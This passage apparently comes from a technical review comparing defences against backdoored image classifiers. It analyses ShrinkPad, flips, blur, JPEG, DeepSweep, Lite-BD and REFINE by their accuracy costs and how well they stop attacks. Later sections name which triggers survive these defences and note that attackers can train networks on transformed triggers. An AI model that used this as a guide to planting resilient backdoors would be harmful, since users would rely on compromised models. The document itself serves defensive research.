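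ShrinkPad-4 makes 23% of a 32×32 canvas black. Replacing an entire photograph with black typically changes its pixels by about 130 levels, so this border alone would produce a difference of roughly 64 levels. To reach 97 levels, the rest of the picture would have to differ from the original by more than 80, almost as much as two unrelated photographs differ. This rough estimate suggests that the border was wider than in Li and colleagues' tests. It also makes a four-pixel shrink on a 256×256 image very unlikely, because that would make only 3% of the canvas black.

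#### Padding colour

Networks usually receive images after normalisation, which subtracts the average brightness and rescales the result. A defender who pads an image with zeros before this step gives it a black border. Padding afterwards gives a grey border, because zero then stands for the average brightness. A network may have learned to ignore one kind of border but not the other.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained networks on shrunken and padded triggers, and they worried that the black border could itself become a trigger. They therefore transformed the clean training images in the same way, so that a black border no longer indicated the attacker's label.

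A black border doesn't easily explain why accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell to 28.1%. The clothes in this dataset already appear on a black background, which black padding only widens. Either the padding wasn't black, or the clothes' new size and position caused most of the errors.

#### Dataset

Objects vary less in size and position in Fashion-MNIST and GTSRB images than in CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. Each Fashion-MNIST item is centred and scaled to fill the frame, and GTSRB images are close crops around a sign. Without augmentation, both training sets therefore contain hardly any small or off-centre examples.

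GTSRB also has several speed-limit signs that differ only in their digits. In a 32×32 image, a digit is only a few pixels wide, and shrinking can blur the strokes that distinguish a 3 from an 8. Both papers that tested GTSRB report larger drops in clean accuracy on it than on CIFAR-10.

However, the dataset can't be the main cause, because the two papers' results differ by 43 points on GTSRB itself (51.4% and 8.2%). Within Yu and colleagues' GTSRB tests, accuracy after ShrinkPad ranged from 41.8% to 65.8%, although the networks were all about 98% accurate before it. High accuracy on ordinary test images is therefore a poor predictor of how well a network tolerates shrinking.

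#### Pretraining

CLIP lost only 0.3 points on Caltech101 and 2.6 on OxfordPets. Its developers trained it on hundreds of millions of internet images, which show objects in many sizes and positions and with many kinds of border. This probably made it less sensitive to a smaller picture in a black frame.

The ResNet-34 networks on Imagenette probably lacked the advantage of pretraining. They were mostly 84% to 86% accurate before the defence, which is low for a network pretrained on ImageNet, the source of Imagenette's ten classes. But CLIP also has a different design and the classes differ, so these results don't isolate the effect of pretraining. The larger loss on OxfordPets may reflect the finer detail needed to tell breeds apart.

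To separate these causes, someone would have to train the same network with and without crops, then vary the shrink size and border colour one at a time. None of the four papers reports such an experiment.

### Do large images lose less?

In tests by Yu and colleagues, the transformations reduced clean accuracy more on small images than on large ones. Excluding PhysicalBA, the average loss was 29.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.2 on Imagenette. One possible reason is that large images keep plenty of detail after shrinking. Another is that Imagenette's classes, which include a church, a parachute and a petrol pump, are easy to distinguish.

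Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found no such difference, as accuracy fell by an average of 18.6 points on both datasets. Both sets of images were large in pixels, but enlarging the CIFAR-10 images had added no detail. If shrinking reduced the width by a similar proportion in both cases, it would have removed a similar share of each picture, which may be why the losses were equal.

Shrinking a 224×224 image by a fixed four pixels would leave only 3.5% of the canvas black and move no part of the picture by more than 2% of the width. Yet for the network with the Blended backdoor, accuracy on the enlarged CIFAR-10 images fell from 91.0% to 41.7%. As with the other 2026 papers, the defence was probably much stronger than ShrinkPad-4 is on a large image.

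The loss of clean accuracy also varies widely between networks, which the averages don't show. On ImageNet-10, ShrinkPad lowered clean accuracy by 13.0 points for BadNets, 18.2 for Blended and 2.7 for a physical trigger when the networks were trained to give every triggered image the same label. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy then trained networks in which the trigger changes each class to a different wrong one. Clean accuracy fell by only 3.9 points for BadNets and 3.1 for Blended, and rose by 0.2 for the physical trigger. Clean images contain no trigger in either case, so the differences must come from the networks or from how the tests were run.

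For BadNets on CIFAR-10, this paper reports 70.37% accuracy after ShrinkPad with both a 3×3 and a 7×7 trigger, although the two networks scored 91.29% and 82.31% without a defence. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, and one figure may be a copy of the other, so this result needs particular caution.

None of the tests compared here uses all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The largest uses 100 and covers blur and JPEG but not ShrinkPad. Small accuracy losses on ten easily distinguished classes may not carry over to full ImageNet, which includes more than a hundred breeds of dog.

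### Where a flip changes the correct answer

Flip reduces clean accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10, because a flipped photograph of a horse still shows a horse. But a flipped "keep left" sign looks like a "keep right" sign, so a network that is better at recognising signs will misclassify it more reliably.

GTSRB has four pairs of classes that are mirror images of each other:

- dangerous curve to the left, and to the right
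- turn left ahead, and turn right ahead
- straight or left, and straight or right
- keep left, and keep right

These eight classes contain 1,440 of the 12,630 test images, or 11.4%. A network that identified every sign exactly as it appeared would misclassify all 1,440 after a flip. Another 4,320 images, or 34%, show a speed limit or the end of one. A flip reverses their digits, and it is hard to predict how a network would label them.

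The 11.4% loss is calculated, not measured. Li and colleagues tested Flip only on CIFAR-10, and the 2026 papers didn't test it.

A defender who knows the classes can correct mirrored pairs by swapping their labels after the flip, so that "keep left" becomes "keep right". This doesn't help with text, because most mirrored words and numbers don't match any class. Swapping labels can also fail for single letters, since a mirrored "b" looks like a "d" and a reading system would also have to reverse the order of the letters.

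Training on randomly flipped images makes a network less sensitive to flips. But if the labels stay the same, the training data contains "keep left" signs pointing in both directions, and the network can no longer distinguish them from "keep right" signs. ShrinkPad, blurring and JPEG compression don't have this problem because they preserve left and right.

### The cost of JPEG and blur

In 2017, Das and colleagues studied how JPEG compression affects accuracy on clean images as part of their work on adversarial examples. On uncompressed images, their small CIFAR-10 network was 82.9% accurate, and a slightly larger network for 48×48-pixel traffic signs was 97.8% accurate. The networks made more mistakes as the JPEG quality was lowered from 100 to 20, which they attributed mainly to distortions from the compression itself. They show the CIFAR-10 accuracy at each quality setting in a bar chart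 without exact values.

Yang and colleagues give more recent figures for ResNet-18 networks with a checkerboard backdoor. They trained the networks with standard spatial augmentation on CIFAR-10 and on 224×224 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. The table shows clean accuracy in percent, with the percentage-point loss in brackets.

| Filter | CIFAR-10, 32×32 | 100 ImageNet classes, 224×224 |
|---|---|---|
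| None | 94.6 | 69.9 |
| Gaussian 3×3, σ = 0.5 | 94.3 (0.3) | 69.5 (0.4) |
| Gaussian 3×3, σ = 1 | 93.1 (1.5) | 67.7 (2.3) |
| Gaussian 3×3, σ = 2 | 92.5 (2.1) | 67.1 (2.8) |
| Averaging 3×3 | 93.0 (1.6) | 67.2 (2.8) |
| Averaging 5×5 | 88.4 (6.1) | 67.5 (2.4) |
| JPEG quality 95 | 93.9 (0.7) | 69.3 (0.7) |
| JPEG quality 85 | 92.4 (2.1) | 69.5 (0.4) |
| JPEG quality 75 | 91.5 (3.1) | 69.4 (0.5) |
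| JPEG quality 50 | 89.7 (4.8) | 68.0 (1.9) |

Stronger JPEG compression, at quality 50, lowered clean accuracy by 4.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 points on the large photographs. Each of JPEG's 8×8-pixel blocks covers a sixteenth of a CIFAR-10 image, and the details that JPEG discards may include an animal's ear or a car's wheel. In a 224×224 image, a block covers 1/784 of the image, and the same details usually extend over many blocks.

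Image size matters in a similar way for the 5×5 averaging filter, which is 16% as wide as a CIFAR-10 image but only 2% as wide as the larger images. The filter lowered clean accuracy by 6.1 points on CIFAR-10 and by 2.4 points on the larger images.

The 3×3 filters are an exception to this pattern, as they reduce accuracy slightly more on the large images. This may be partly because the 100-class task is harder and more images are close to being misclassified. Relative to the original error rate, however, errors increased more on CIFAR-10. The Gaussian blur with σ = 1 raised the error rate from 5.5% to 6.9% on CIFAR-10, an increase of about a quarter, and from 30.1% to 32.3% on the large images, an increase of less than a tenth.

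#### Why a buyer may lose more

The losses may be larger for someone who buys a finished network and can filter only the images they send to it. The attack success rates and some of the clean accuracies in the same experiments suggest that Yang and colleagues also filtered the training images, which would let a network adapt to blur and compression.

Yang and colleagues also removed the 256 highest-frequency coefficients from each colour channel. On CIFAR-10, where this is a quarter of the coefficients, accuracy fell by 0.6 points. On 224×224 images, where it is only 0.5% of them and the change should be almost invisible, accuracy fell by 1.9 points. Removing 64 coefficients on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy from 94.6% to 94.9%. Filtering the inputs of a fixed network would be unlikely to produce these results, but training a new network for each setting could, because accuracy varies somewhat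 between training runs, even in averages over five runs.

If this is right, differences of a point or less in the table mean little, and the figures apply to a developer who can retrain the network. Das and colleagues found that networks trained on compressed images generally handled compression better than the original network, especially at low quality. The loss at quality 50 should therefore be larger for a buyer than the table shows, particularly on small images.

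There is even less evidence on plain resizing. Miah and Bi measured clean accuracy after halving and enlarging CIFAR-10 images, but they tested only 100 images, too few to detect losses of the size shown in the table.

### How common must attacks be for the defence to pay off?

Whether a loss is acceptable depends partly on how many incoming images carry the trigger. Suppose a defence lowers clean accuracy by L points and raises poisoned accuracy by G points. If a share q of the images is triggered, the defence improves overall accuracy only when:

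q > L / (L + G)

The next table applies this formula to ShrinkPad results from Yu and colleagues. The attack is BadNets for the first three datasets and one on CLIP for the other two.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy lost, L | Poisoned accuracy gained, G | Share of triggered images needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 56.5 | 36.1 | 61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30.4 | 47.9 | 39% |
| Imagenette | 12.8 | 59.0 | 18% |
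| OxfordPets | 2.6 | 45.8 | 5.4% |
| Caltech101 | 0.3 | 88.4 | 0.3% |

For ShrinkPad to prevent more errors than it causes, about three in five GTSRB signs would have to carry the trigger, compared with three in a thousand Caltech101 images.

Overall accuracy counts all errors equally, though some are often more serious than others. An attacker can choose which stop sign to alter and which wrong label the network will give it, so a defender may accept many harmless errors to prevent one dangerous one. But this argument is weak when the network misreads more than half of ordinary traffic signs with the defence applied, because some of those mistakes will be dangerous too.

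### Running time

ShrinkPad is fast. Yu and colleagues timed it on 50 Imagenette images of 256×256 pixels, using an Nvidia A100 graphics card. It took an average of 4.7 milliseconds per image and used at most 101 megabytes of the card's memory. Processing a million images one after another at this speed would take about 78 minutes.

Defences that rebuild the image with a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by gradually removing noise, were far slower on the same card. ZIP, one such defence, took 1.04 seconds per image, or about 12 days for a million images. DataElixir, another, took 15.3 seconds, or about 177 days.

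ZIP is slow even on small images. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, also used an A100 and found that ZIP took 1.40 to 1.45 seconds per CIFAR-10 image.

None of these papers gives separate times for flipping, blurring or JPEG compression, but the arithmetic in a blur is easy to estimate. A 3×3 blur of a 256×256 colour image needs nine multiplications for each of 196,608 values, or about 1.8 million. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy give a figure of 1.8 billion operations for one ResNet-18 prediction, about a thousand times as many. A flip needs no multiplication because it only reorders the pixels.

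## Can retraining the classifier or restoring the image reduce that cost?

A strong transformation lowers accuracy less if the classifier is retrained to recognise transformed images, as in *DeepSweep*, or if another network repairs the images before classification, as in Lite-BD. On CIFAR-10, each method reduced attack success to about 7% on average, though against different attacks. Clean accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points with DeepSweep and 5 with Lite-BD.

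### How DeepSweep selects transformations

Qiu and colleagues built DeepSweep to search for a good combination of transformations. They started with 71 of them, including flips, crops, blurs, JPEG compression and colour changes, and with eight backdoored networks. Three of the backdoors guided the search:

- an "L2" trigger, which is a nearly invisible pattern on CIFAR-10 images
- an "L0" trigger, which changes a few pixels in the bottom right corner of CIFAR-10 images and remains visible
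- a watermark across photographs from PubFig, a collection of 83 celebrities' faces

The other five backdoors served only to check the result. The search worked as follows:

1. Apply each transformation to 200 clean and 200 triggered images per attack, and discard it unless clean accuracy stays above 70% for all three attacks.
2. Rank the remaining transformations by average attack success and keep the best six.
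3. Apply all six, one after another, to 10,000 clean images. Fine-tune the network on the results, which means continuing its training, for five epochs (passes through the images).
4. Test the possible combinations of the six on images sent to the fine-tuned network, and choose the one with the lowest attack success.

The table shows how each of the six performed alone, before any fine-tuning. Each pair gives clean accuracy followed by attack success, in percent.

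| Transformation | Average attack success | L2 | L0 | Face watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 90.0 / 98.5 | 89.5 / 98.0 | 96.0 / 100 |
| Random shift, rotation and scaling | 58.3 | 80.5 / 64.5 | 84.0 / 25.0 | 74.0 / 87.0 |
| Median filter after brightening | 59.5 | 79.0 / 68.0 | 81.5 / 28.5 | 94.0 / 82.0 |
| Median filter after shrinking by a fifth | 67.1 | 84.5 / 67.0 | 87.0 / 50.5 | 94.5 / 83.9 |
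| Random resizing and padding | 73.8 | 84.5 / 65.0 | 87.5 / 62.5 | 95.5 / 94.0 |
| Median filter after darkening and shrinking | 78.3 | 73.5 / 71.5 | 70.5 / 64.5 | 83.5 / 99.0 |
| Lens-like distortion | 89.2 | 71.5 / 97.0 | 89.0 / 99.0 | 95.5 / 89.0 |

No single transformation brought average attack success below 50%. The best one shifts the image by up to 16% of its width, rotates it by up to 4° and changes its size by up to 16%.

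Two of the published averages don't match the individual results. The three figures for the lens-like distortion average 95.0%, not the published 89.2%, and those for the random shift average 58.8%. In a later test on the same three attacks, a plain flip averaged 77.5% and kept clean accuracy at 89% or higher, which is better than two of the six chosen transformations. The flips in the original set of 71 may have been random and left some images unchanged, which would explain why no flip was selected.

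The search chose three of the six transformations for incoming images. The defence brightens the image and applies a median filter, then shrinks it and filters it again, and finally shifts, rotates and scales it randomly.

### Results on all eight attacks

Qiu and colleagues compared this defence with Flip and ShrinkPad-4, both without fine-tuning. The "square" and BadNets triggers are patches in the bottom right corner. In the all-to-all attack, the trigger makes the classifier predict the class listed after the correct one. Each pair of numbers again gives clean accuracy and attack success.

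| Attack | No defence | DeepSweep | Flip | ShrinkPad-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 90.0 / 98.5 | 81.0 / 18.0 | 90.0 / 96.5 | 85.5 / 73.5 |
| L0, CIFAR-10 | 89.5 / 99.0 | 82.5 / 8.0 | 89.0 / 97.5 | 85.0 / 98.5 |
| Watermark, PubFig | 96.0 / 100 | 91.0 / 1.0 | 93.0 / 38.5 | 96.0 / 99.5 |
| Watermark, CIFAR-10 | 83.0 / 100 | 78.5 / 4.5 | 83.0 / 88.0 | 72.0 / 100 |
| Square, CIFAR-10 | 88.0 / 100 | 78.0 / 4.0 | 77.5 / 9.0 | 80.0 / 7.5 |
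| Square, PubFig | 95.5 / 100 | 87.0 / 1.5 | 91.5 / 1.5 | 94.0 / 1.5 |
| BadNets, GTSRB | 96.0 / 98.5 | 90.5 / 3.5 | 53.5 / 0.5 | 94.5 / 8.0 |
| BadNets all-to-all, CIFAR-10 | 87.5 / 67.0 | 76.5 / 2.0 | 85.5 / 2.0 | 62.5 / 13.0 |
| Average | 90.7 / 95.4 | 83.1 / 5.3 | 82.8 / 41.7 | 83.7 / 50.2 |

Another table in the paper gives different figures for the CIFAR-10 watermark, but they are identical to those for the L2 attack and are probably a copying error. The figures used here agree with the published averages.

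DeepSweep, Flip and ShrinkPad-4 all averaged about 83% clean accuracy, so DeepSweep preserved no more of it than the simple transformations. DeepSweep did reduce attack success much further, but almost entirely on the L2, L0 and watermark attacks, where attack success averaged 8% with DeepSweep, 80% with Flip and 93% with ShrinkPad-4. Against the four square and BadNets patches, it averaged 3.3% with Flip and 2.8% with DeepSweep, so retraining the network added almost no protection.

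Flipping the images lowered clean accuracy on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, from 96.0% to 53.5%, a loss of 42.5 points. Signs that are mirror images of each other can account for only about 11 of those points, and most of the rest probably comes from reversed speed-limit digits.

Each figure comes from 200 images, so an accuracy of 83% has a margin of error of about five points. Qiu and colleagues also didn't measure poisoned accuracy, the share of triggered images that received the right label.

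### How much of the gain comes from fine-tuning?

Qiu and colleagues also tested the two parts of the defence separately against the three attacks used in the search. The table shows the averages over these attacks, in percent.

| Fine-tuned on transformed images | Transformations on incoming images | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 91.8 | 99.2 |
| No | All six | 55.2 | 30.5 |
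| Yes | None | 82.8 | 16.7 |
| Yes | All six | 81.2 | 9.8 |
| Yes | Chosen three | 84.8 | 9.0 |

Fine-tuning alone reduced attack success by 82.5 points, and adding the three transformations reduced it by another 7.7. All six transformations alone reduced it by 68.7 points, and adding fine-tuning reduced it by another 20.7. The measured reduction from each method depends on the order because both stop many of the same attacks. Fine-tuning had the larger effect both when each method was used alone and when each was added second.

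Fine-tuning also made the strong transformations usable, raising the network's clean accuracy under the six transformations from 55.2% to 81.2%. But it reduced accuracy on untransformed images to 82.8%, nine points below the original network. Applying the three chosen transformations to incoming images raised accuracy by two points, perhaps because the transformed images resemble those used for fine-tuning.

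These averages include two face attacks that responded very differently. Fine-tuning alone reduced the watermark's success from 100% to 0%, whereas ShrinkPad-4 left it at 99.5%. For the square on the same dataset, fine-tuning alone left attack success as high as 100%, whereas a flip or ShrinkPad-4 without fine-tuning reduced it to 1.5%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger therefore has a good reason to both fine-tune the classifier and transform the image.

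Qiu and colleagues did not test the three chosen transformations on a network without fine-tuning, which would have isolated the transformations' effect. They have released the original and fine-tuned networks for the face watermark, so others could run this test for that attack.

They also did not fine-tune a network on untransformed images for comparison, though other results suggest that this would have worked poorly. In *REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025), ordinary fine-tuning of a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor reduced attack success only from 100% to 91.7%. Zhu et al. (2023), in *Enhancing Fine Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness Aware Minimization*, found that ordinary fine-tuning left a network's weights mostly unchanged.

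Fine-tuning can strengthen a backdoor that another defence has weakened. Qiu and colleagues pruned their networks and then fine-tuned them on clean images for one epoch. The fine-tuning raised the watermark attack's success rate from 19.5% to 65.0% on CIFAR-10, and that of BadNets from 2.0% to 54.5% on GTSRB.

Transformed images probably work better because the network makes more mistakes on them. It already labels ordinary clean images well, so training on them changes the weights very little. Distorted images cause larger changes, which may also disrupt the backdoor.

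### What fine-tuning requires

DeepSweep requires access to the network's weights, so customers of an online classifier can't use it. Its fine-tuning takes little compute. Five epochs on 10,000 images involve processing an image 50,000 times, compared with 10 million times in the 200 epochs that Qiu and colleagues used to train their CIFAR-10 networks.

The clean images are harder to obtain. 10,000 images are a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set, but about 90% of the PubFig training set, which has only 11,070. A defender with that many trustworthy photographs could train a new network and discard the suspicious one. None of these tests shows how well DeepSweep works with a few hundred images.

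### Restoring the image with Lite-BD

Lite-BD, by Miah and Bi, leaves the classifier unchanged and needs no clean images from the defender. It relies on a super-resolution network, which enlarges a small image and fills in plausible detail. Miah and Bi used two such networks, Real-ESRGAN and SwinIR, both already trained on other images. They reason that these networks have learned what natural images look like and so won't recreate a trigger that shrinking has broken up.

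The defence has two stages:

1. **Shrink and restore.** The defender records the classifier's label for the original image, shrinks the image by a random factor and enlarges it with the super-resolution network. If the classifier gives the restored image a different label, the defender accepts that image and stops.
2. **Remove frequencies.** If the label is the same, a Fourier transform splits the restored image into waves. The defender groups them into bands from low to high frequency, then makes one version of the image without each band. If any of these versions changes the label, the defender takes the one that lacks the highest such band and sharpens its edges.

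If nothing changes the label, Lite-BD treats the image as clean and returns the original, so the image is not damaged.

Miah and Bi tested ten attacks on each of three datasets. The table gives the averages, in percent, and the time per image.

| Dataset | Enlarging network | Clean accuracy, before → after | Poisoned accuracy | Attack success | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Real-ESRGAN | 93.3 → 88.2 | 82.1 | 7.2 | 0.05 |
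| CIFAR-10 | SwinIR | 93.3 → 86.3 | 73.6 | 8.3 | 0.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Real-ESRGAN | 93.7 → 73.4 | 64.2 | 11.3 | 0.07 |
| Fashion-MNIST | SwinIR | 93.7 → 79.3 | 59.9 | 17.5 | 0.11 |
| GTSRB | Real-ESRGAN | 93.3 → 82.6 | 68.0 | 20.0 | 0.09 |
| GTSRB | SwinIR | 93.3 → 90.6 | 62.3 | 27.7 | 0.08 |

Lite-BD's 5.1-point loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 is small for such a strong transformation. In the paper's comparison of ten transformations, halving an image and enlarging it with plain interpolation lowered accuracy by 38.4 points on average. ShrinkPad lowered it by 23.7 points in the main tests. Super-resolution probably explains much of the improvement, but Lite-BD also shrinks images by a random factor, which may often be milder than halving, and returns many clean images unchanged.

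Results were weaker on the traffic signs in GTSRB. With Real-ESRGAN, the BadNets patch still succeeded 54.4% of the time, compared with 2.4% on CIFAR-10. With SwinIR, the TrojanNN trigger succeeded 83.0% of the time. One GTSRB result, for an attack called LIRA, must contain an error because it combines 80.4% poisoned accuracy with 51.5% attack success. Both figures could be right only if nearly a third of the test images belonged to the attacker's class, and no GTSRB class is that large.

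The average times may underestimate how long the defence takes in normal use. On CIFAR-10, the Real-ESRGAN version took 0.02 seconds per image for BadNets, which the first stage usually stops, but 0.11 to 0.12 seconds for SIG and the low-frequency trigger, which usually require the second stage. This suggests that Miah and Bi timed triggered images. Most clean images keep their label in the first stage and go through the whole second stage, so they should also take about 0.1 seconds.

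### Does a changed label mean that the trigger is broken?

Lite-BD treats any change of label as a sign that it has removed a trigger. This is valid only if the original label was wrong. If a clean picture of a truck already has the label "truck", any change is a new mistake, which Lite-BD treats as a successful repair.

The more frequency bands the second stage uses, the more chances it has to make such mistakes. With ten bands, the classifier would label 11 altered versions of each clean image. If each version independently had a 1% chance of changing a correct label, Lite-BD would mislabel about 10% of these images (1 − 0.99¹¹). In practice the chances are not independent, because an image near the boundary between two classes is likely to change label in several versions.

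The published results show signs of this damage. On Fashion-MNIST with BppAttack, the Real-ESRGAN version labelled 79.5% of triggered images correctly but only 54.7% of clean ones. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, the figures were 91.1% and 86.5%. A defence would normally do at least as well on clean images as on triggered ones.

The two stages can explain this reversal. Restoring a triggered truck usually changes its label from "deer" to "truck", and the process stops there. A clean truck keeps its label after restoration and then has to keep it through the removal of every frequency band. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the first stage alone gave 91.9% poisoned accuracy, which is a rough estimate of how well the network recognises any restored image. Clean accuracy was 95.0% before the defence and 86.5% after both stages. By this estimate, the second stage caused about five of the 8.5 percentage points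 lost.

Even on a triggered image, a new label may be wrong. Lite-BD reduced the success of SIG on MobileNetV1, a smaller type of network, to 0.4%, but poisoned accuracy was only 26.2%. Nearly three quarters of the triggered images received another wrong label. Poisoned accuracy is the more informative measure here because low attack success is partly built into Lite-BD, which searches for any version of the image that does not get the original label.

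Adding a shrink-and-restore stage before frequency removal can make the defence less effective. Against SIG on CIFAR-10, frequency removal alone gave 63.2% poisoned accuracy and 3.2% attack success. With the shrink-and-restore stage first, poisoned accuracy fell to 48.4% and attack success rose to 22.6%. The first stage may have accepted some wrong labels and made the trigger harder to filter out of the other images. For the low-frequency trigger, this smaller test of 1,000 images gave 74.8% poisoned accuracy, compared with 89.3% in the main results. That gap is too large to be due to chance with a sample of this size, so the exact figures for this trigger are uncertain.

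A defender could accept a new label only if several altered versions of the image receive it. This might protect clean images near a class boundary, but it would let through more triggers that depend on a single frequency band.

### Paying with data, queries or computation

Plain transformations face a trade-off, according to Chen, Shao and colleagues, because the defender doesn't know which features of an image belong to the trigger and so has to change all of them, including those that identify the object. When they increased ShrinkPad's padding on CIFAR-10, BadNets succeeded less often, but clean accuracy also fell.

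They also prove a limit on how far a transformation can change the classifier's predictions:

average change in prediction ≤ 2α√K · W₁

Here K is the number of classes, α depends on the distribution of the transformed images, and W₁ measures how far the transformation moves the network's internal features. If the features barely move, the prediction can't change much, so the attacker's label is likely to remain. A large movement allows the prediction to change, but the new label may still be wrong.

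The REFINE defence changes the meaning of the labels so that the transformation no longer has to preserve the object. It pairs each class with another, such as "truck" with "frog". The defender trains a separate network to turn pictures of trucks into images that the unchanged classifier labels "frog", and a final step converts "frog" back to "truck". Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy fell by only 1.4 points and attack success fell to 1.1%.

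That attack success rate may exaggerate the benefit. If the trigger still makes the classifier answer "deer", the final step changes that answer to another class, and the attack counts as a failure. Without this label swap, attack success stayed between 63% and 99.5% for six of the seven attacks. Chen, Shao and colleagues did not report poisoned accuracy, which would show whether the trigger had stopped working.

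REFINE also needs many clean images, though they can be unlabelled. Clean accuracy was 91.2% when the defender had the full CIFAR-10 dataset and 83.9% with a fifth of it. Training took 36.7 minutes on one graphics card, and processing each image afterwards took less than a millisecond. The standard version requires the classifier's weights. A customer without them can first train a copy of the classifier from its confidence scores, but doing so lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 to 4.1 points in total.

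The table lists what each defence requires and its average results on CIFAR-10. The results for Flip, ShrinkPad-4 and DeepSweep cover the same five attacks. Those for the other two defences cover different attacks, so the table can't be used to rank all five.

| Defence | Access to the classifier | Clean images | Main extra cost | Clean accuracy lost, points | Attack success, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
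| Flip | Labels | None | Almost none | 2.6 | 58.6 |
| ShrinkPad-4 | Labels | None | Almost none | 10.6 | 58.5 |
| DeepSweep | Weights | 10,000 | Five epochs of fine-tuning | 8.3 | 7.3 |
| Lite-BD, Real-ESRGAN | Labels | None | Super-resolution and many queries | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| REFINE | Weights, or scores for training a copy | Up to the full dataset, unlabelled | Training a second network | 1.4 | 1.1 |

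Lite-BD is the only one of the three more elaborate defences that needs neither weights nor clean images, but it queries the classifier many times for most clean images. With ten frequency bands, it would make 12 queries per image instead of one, and an online service may charge per query. In *BDFirewall*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) consider the cost of queries high enough to rule out such defences for many users.

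A customer can avoid the extra queries by using more computation. *Black-Box Backdoor Defense via Zero-Shot Image Purification* (Shi et al., 2023) describes ZIP, which blurs every image and restores it with a diffusion model. ZIP took 34 times as long as Lite-BD in Miah and Bi's CIFAR-10 tests.

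## Which triggers still work after the transformation?

A trigger can survive if the transformation changes it too little to disable it, or if the network learned transformed versions of it during training. Real objects and broad visual features can also survive as triggers, because flips, blurs and compression preserve them along with the rest of the picture.

### Triggers that ShrinkPad changes too little

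Miah and Bi tested ShrinkPad against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, each of which succeeded at least 99.7% of the time without a defence. The table gives the results after ShrinkPad, in percent. Poison Ink hides its trigger along the edges of objects, and LIRA generates a different faint trigger for each image.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | Poisoned accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency trigger | 67.5 | 12.2 | 96.8 |
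| WaNet | 55.6 | 39.5 | 59.2 |
| BppAttack | 72.7 | 34.5 | 58.8 |
| Poison Ink | 67.7 | 29.4 | 53.5 |
| BadNets, 6×6 patch | 69.9 | 38.6 | 49.5 |
| Blended | 73.1 | 35.0 | 29.9 |
| TrojanNN | 68.4 | 47.0 | 23.0 |
| LIRA | 73.8 | 51.7 | 17.0 |
| Label-consistent | 73.2 | 36.4 | 2.5 |
| SIG | 74.2 | 36.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 69.6 | 36.0 | 39.0 |

ShrinkPad barely affected the low-frequency trigger, which changes gradually across the whole image. Shifting a CIFAR-10 image by four pixels moves a wave as wide as the image by only an eighth of its cycle, so most of the pattern still matches. The SIG stripes repeat about every 5.3 pixels, so a shift of 2.7 pixels swaps light and dark. This may be why ShrinkPad stopped SIG but shrinking and enlarging the image in place did not.

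SIG and the label-consistent trigger rarely produced the attacker's label, but the networks correctly classified only 36% of triggered images, compared with about 74% of clean ones.

Some high success rates on Fashion-MNIST are hard to interpret. BppAttack succeeded 100% of the time and WaNet 98.9%, but clean accuracy was only 7.0% and 17.5% respectively. A network that misclassifies most clean images may often assign the attacker's label even without the trigger. Miah and Bi don't report how often clean images from other classes receive that label after ShrinkPad, which would show whether this happened. The low average success rate on GTSRB, 17.3%, is also hard to interpret, because clean accuracy there averaged 8.2%.

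Ahlers and colleagues also found large differences between triggers. They report poisoned accuracy after ShrinkPad, but not attack success or clean accuracy. On GTSRB, poisoned accuracy was 91.7% for FTrojan and 4.1% for Blended. Both networks had the same design and were 97% to 98% accurate on clean images before the defence. The FTrojan network evidently could still classify most signs after ShrinkPad, so the low accuracy for Blended is probably because its trigger still worked.

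Whether a trigger still works may also depend on the classes the model has to tell apart. Yu and colleagues tested BadCLIP, an attack on CLIP that uses a nearly invisible trigger. ShrinkPad reduced its success rate from 98.3% to 0.9% on Caltech101, but only from 99.3% to 47.9% on OxfordPets, possibly because pet breeds look alike, so a weakened trigger can still change the prediction.

### Why did a 6×6 patch survive when a 2×2 patch did not?

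On CIFAR-10, the 6×6 patch in Miah and Bi's test succeeded 49.5% of the time after ShrinkPad, while Yu and colleagues' 2×2 patch succeeded 2.9% of the time. ShrinkPad lowered clean accuracy by about 24 points on average in each paper.

Patch size may help explain which triggers still work. If both patches start in a corner, the 6×6 patch still covers an average of 44% of its original area after ShrinkPad-4, compared with 9% for the 2×2 patch. A larger patch also has more pixels away from its edges, where interpolation mixes in less of the surrounding picture.

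But size can't explain everything, because two other attacks also survived ShrinkPad much better in Miah and Bi's tests. Both papers also tested ZIP, a diffusion-based defence. The table compares attack success on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Attack | ShrinkPad, Yu and colleagues | ShrinkPad, Miah and Bi | ZIP, Yu and colleagues | ZIP, Miah and Bi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 2.9 | 49.5 | 0.9 | 100 |
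| Blended | 0.6 | 29.9 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| WaNet | 13.2 | 59.2 | 9.1 | 5.4 |

With ZIP, the two papers' results differ greatly only for the patch. This suggests that patch size matters, and Miah and Bi propose that the diffusion model may redraw a patch as large as theirs. With ShrinkPad, the results differ for all three attacks, so something besides patch size must also have made the triggers more resistant to ShrinkPad.

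Training augmentation could be the cause, since Miah and Bi probably used random crops. If they cropped the images after stamping them, the networks would have learned to recognise triggers in slightly different positions, which would help the triggers survive ShrinkPad but not ZIP. A difference in ShrinkPad's strength could have had a similar effect. Testing both patch sizes on the same type of network, with the same training and the same shrink, would separate these causes.

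### Networks trained on transformed triggers

An attacker who expects a transformation can prepare the network for it by applying it to the training images. Li and colleagues randomly flipped, shrank and padded both the poisoned and the clean training images, shrinking them by at most four pixels. The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10, in percent, first for VGG-19 and then for ResNet-34.

| Attack | No defence | Flip | ShrinkPad-2 | ShrinkPad-4 |
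|---|---|---|---|---|
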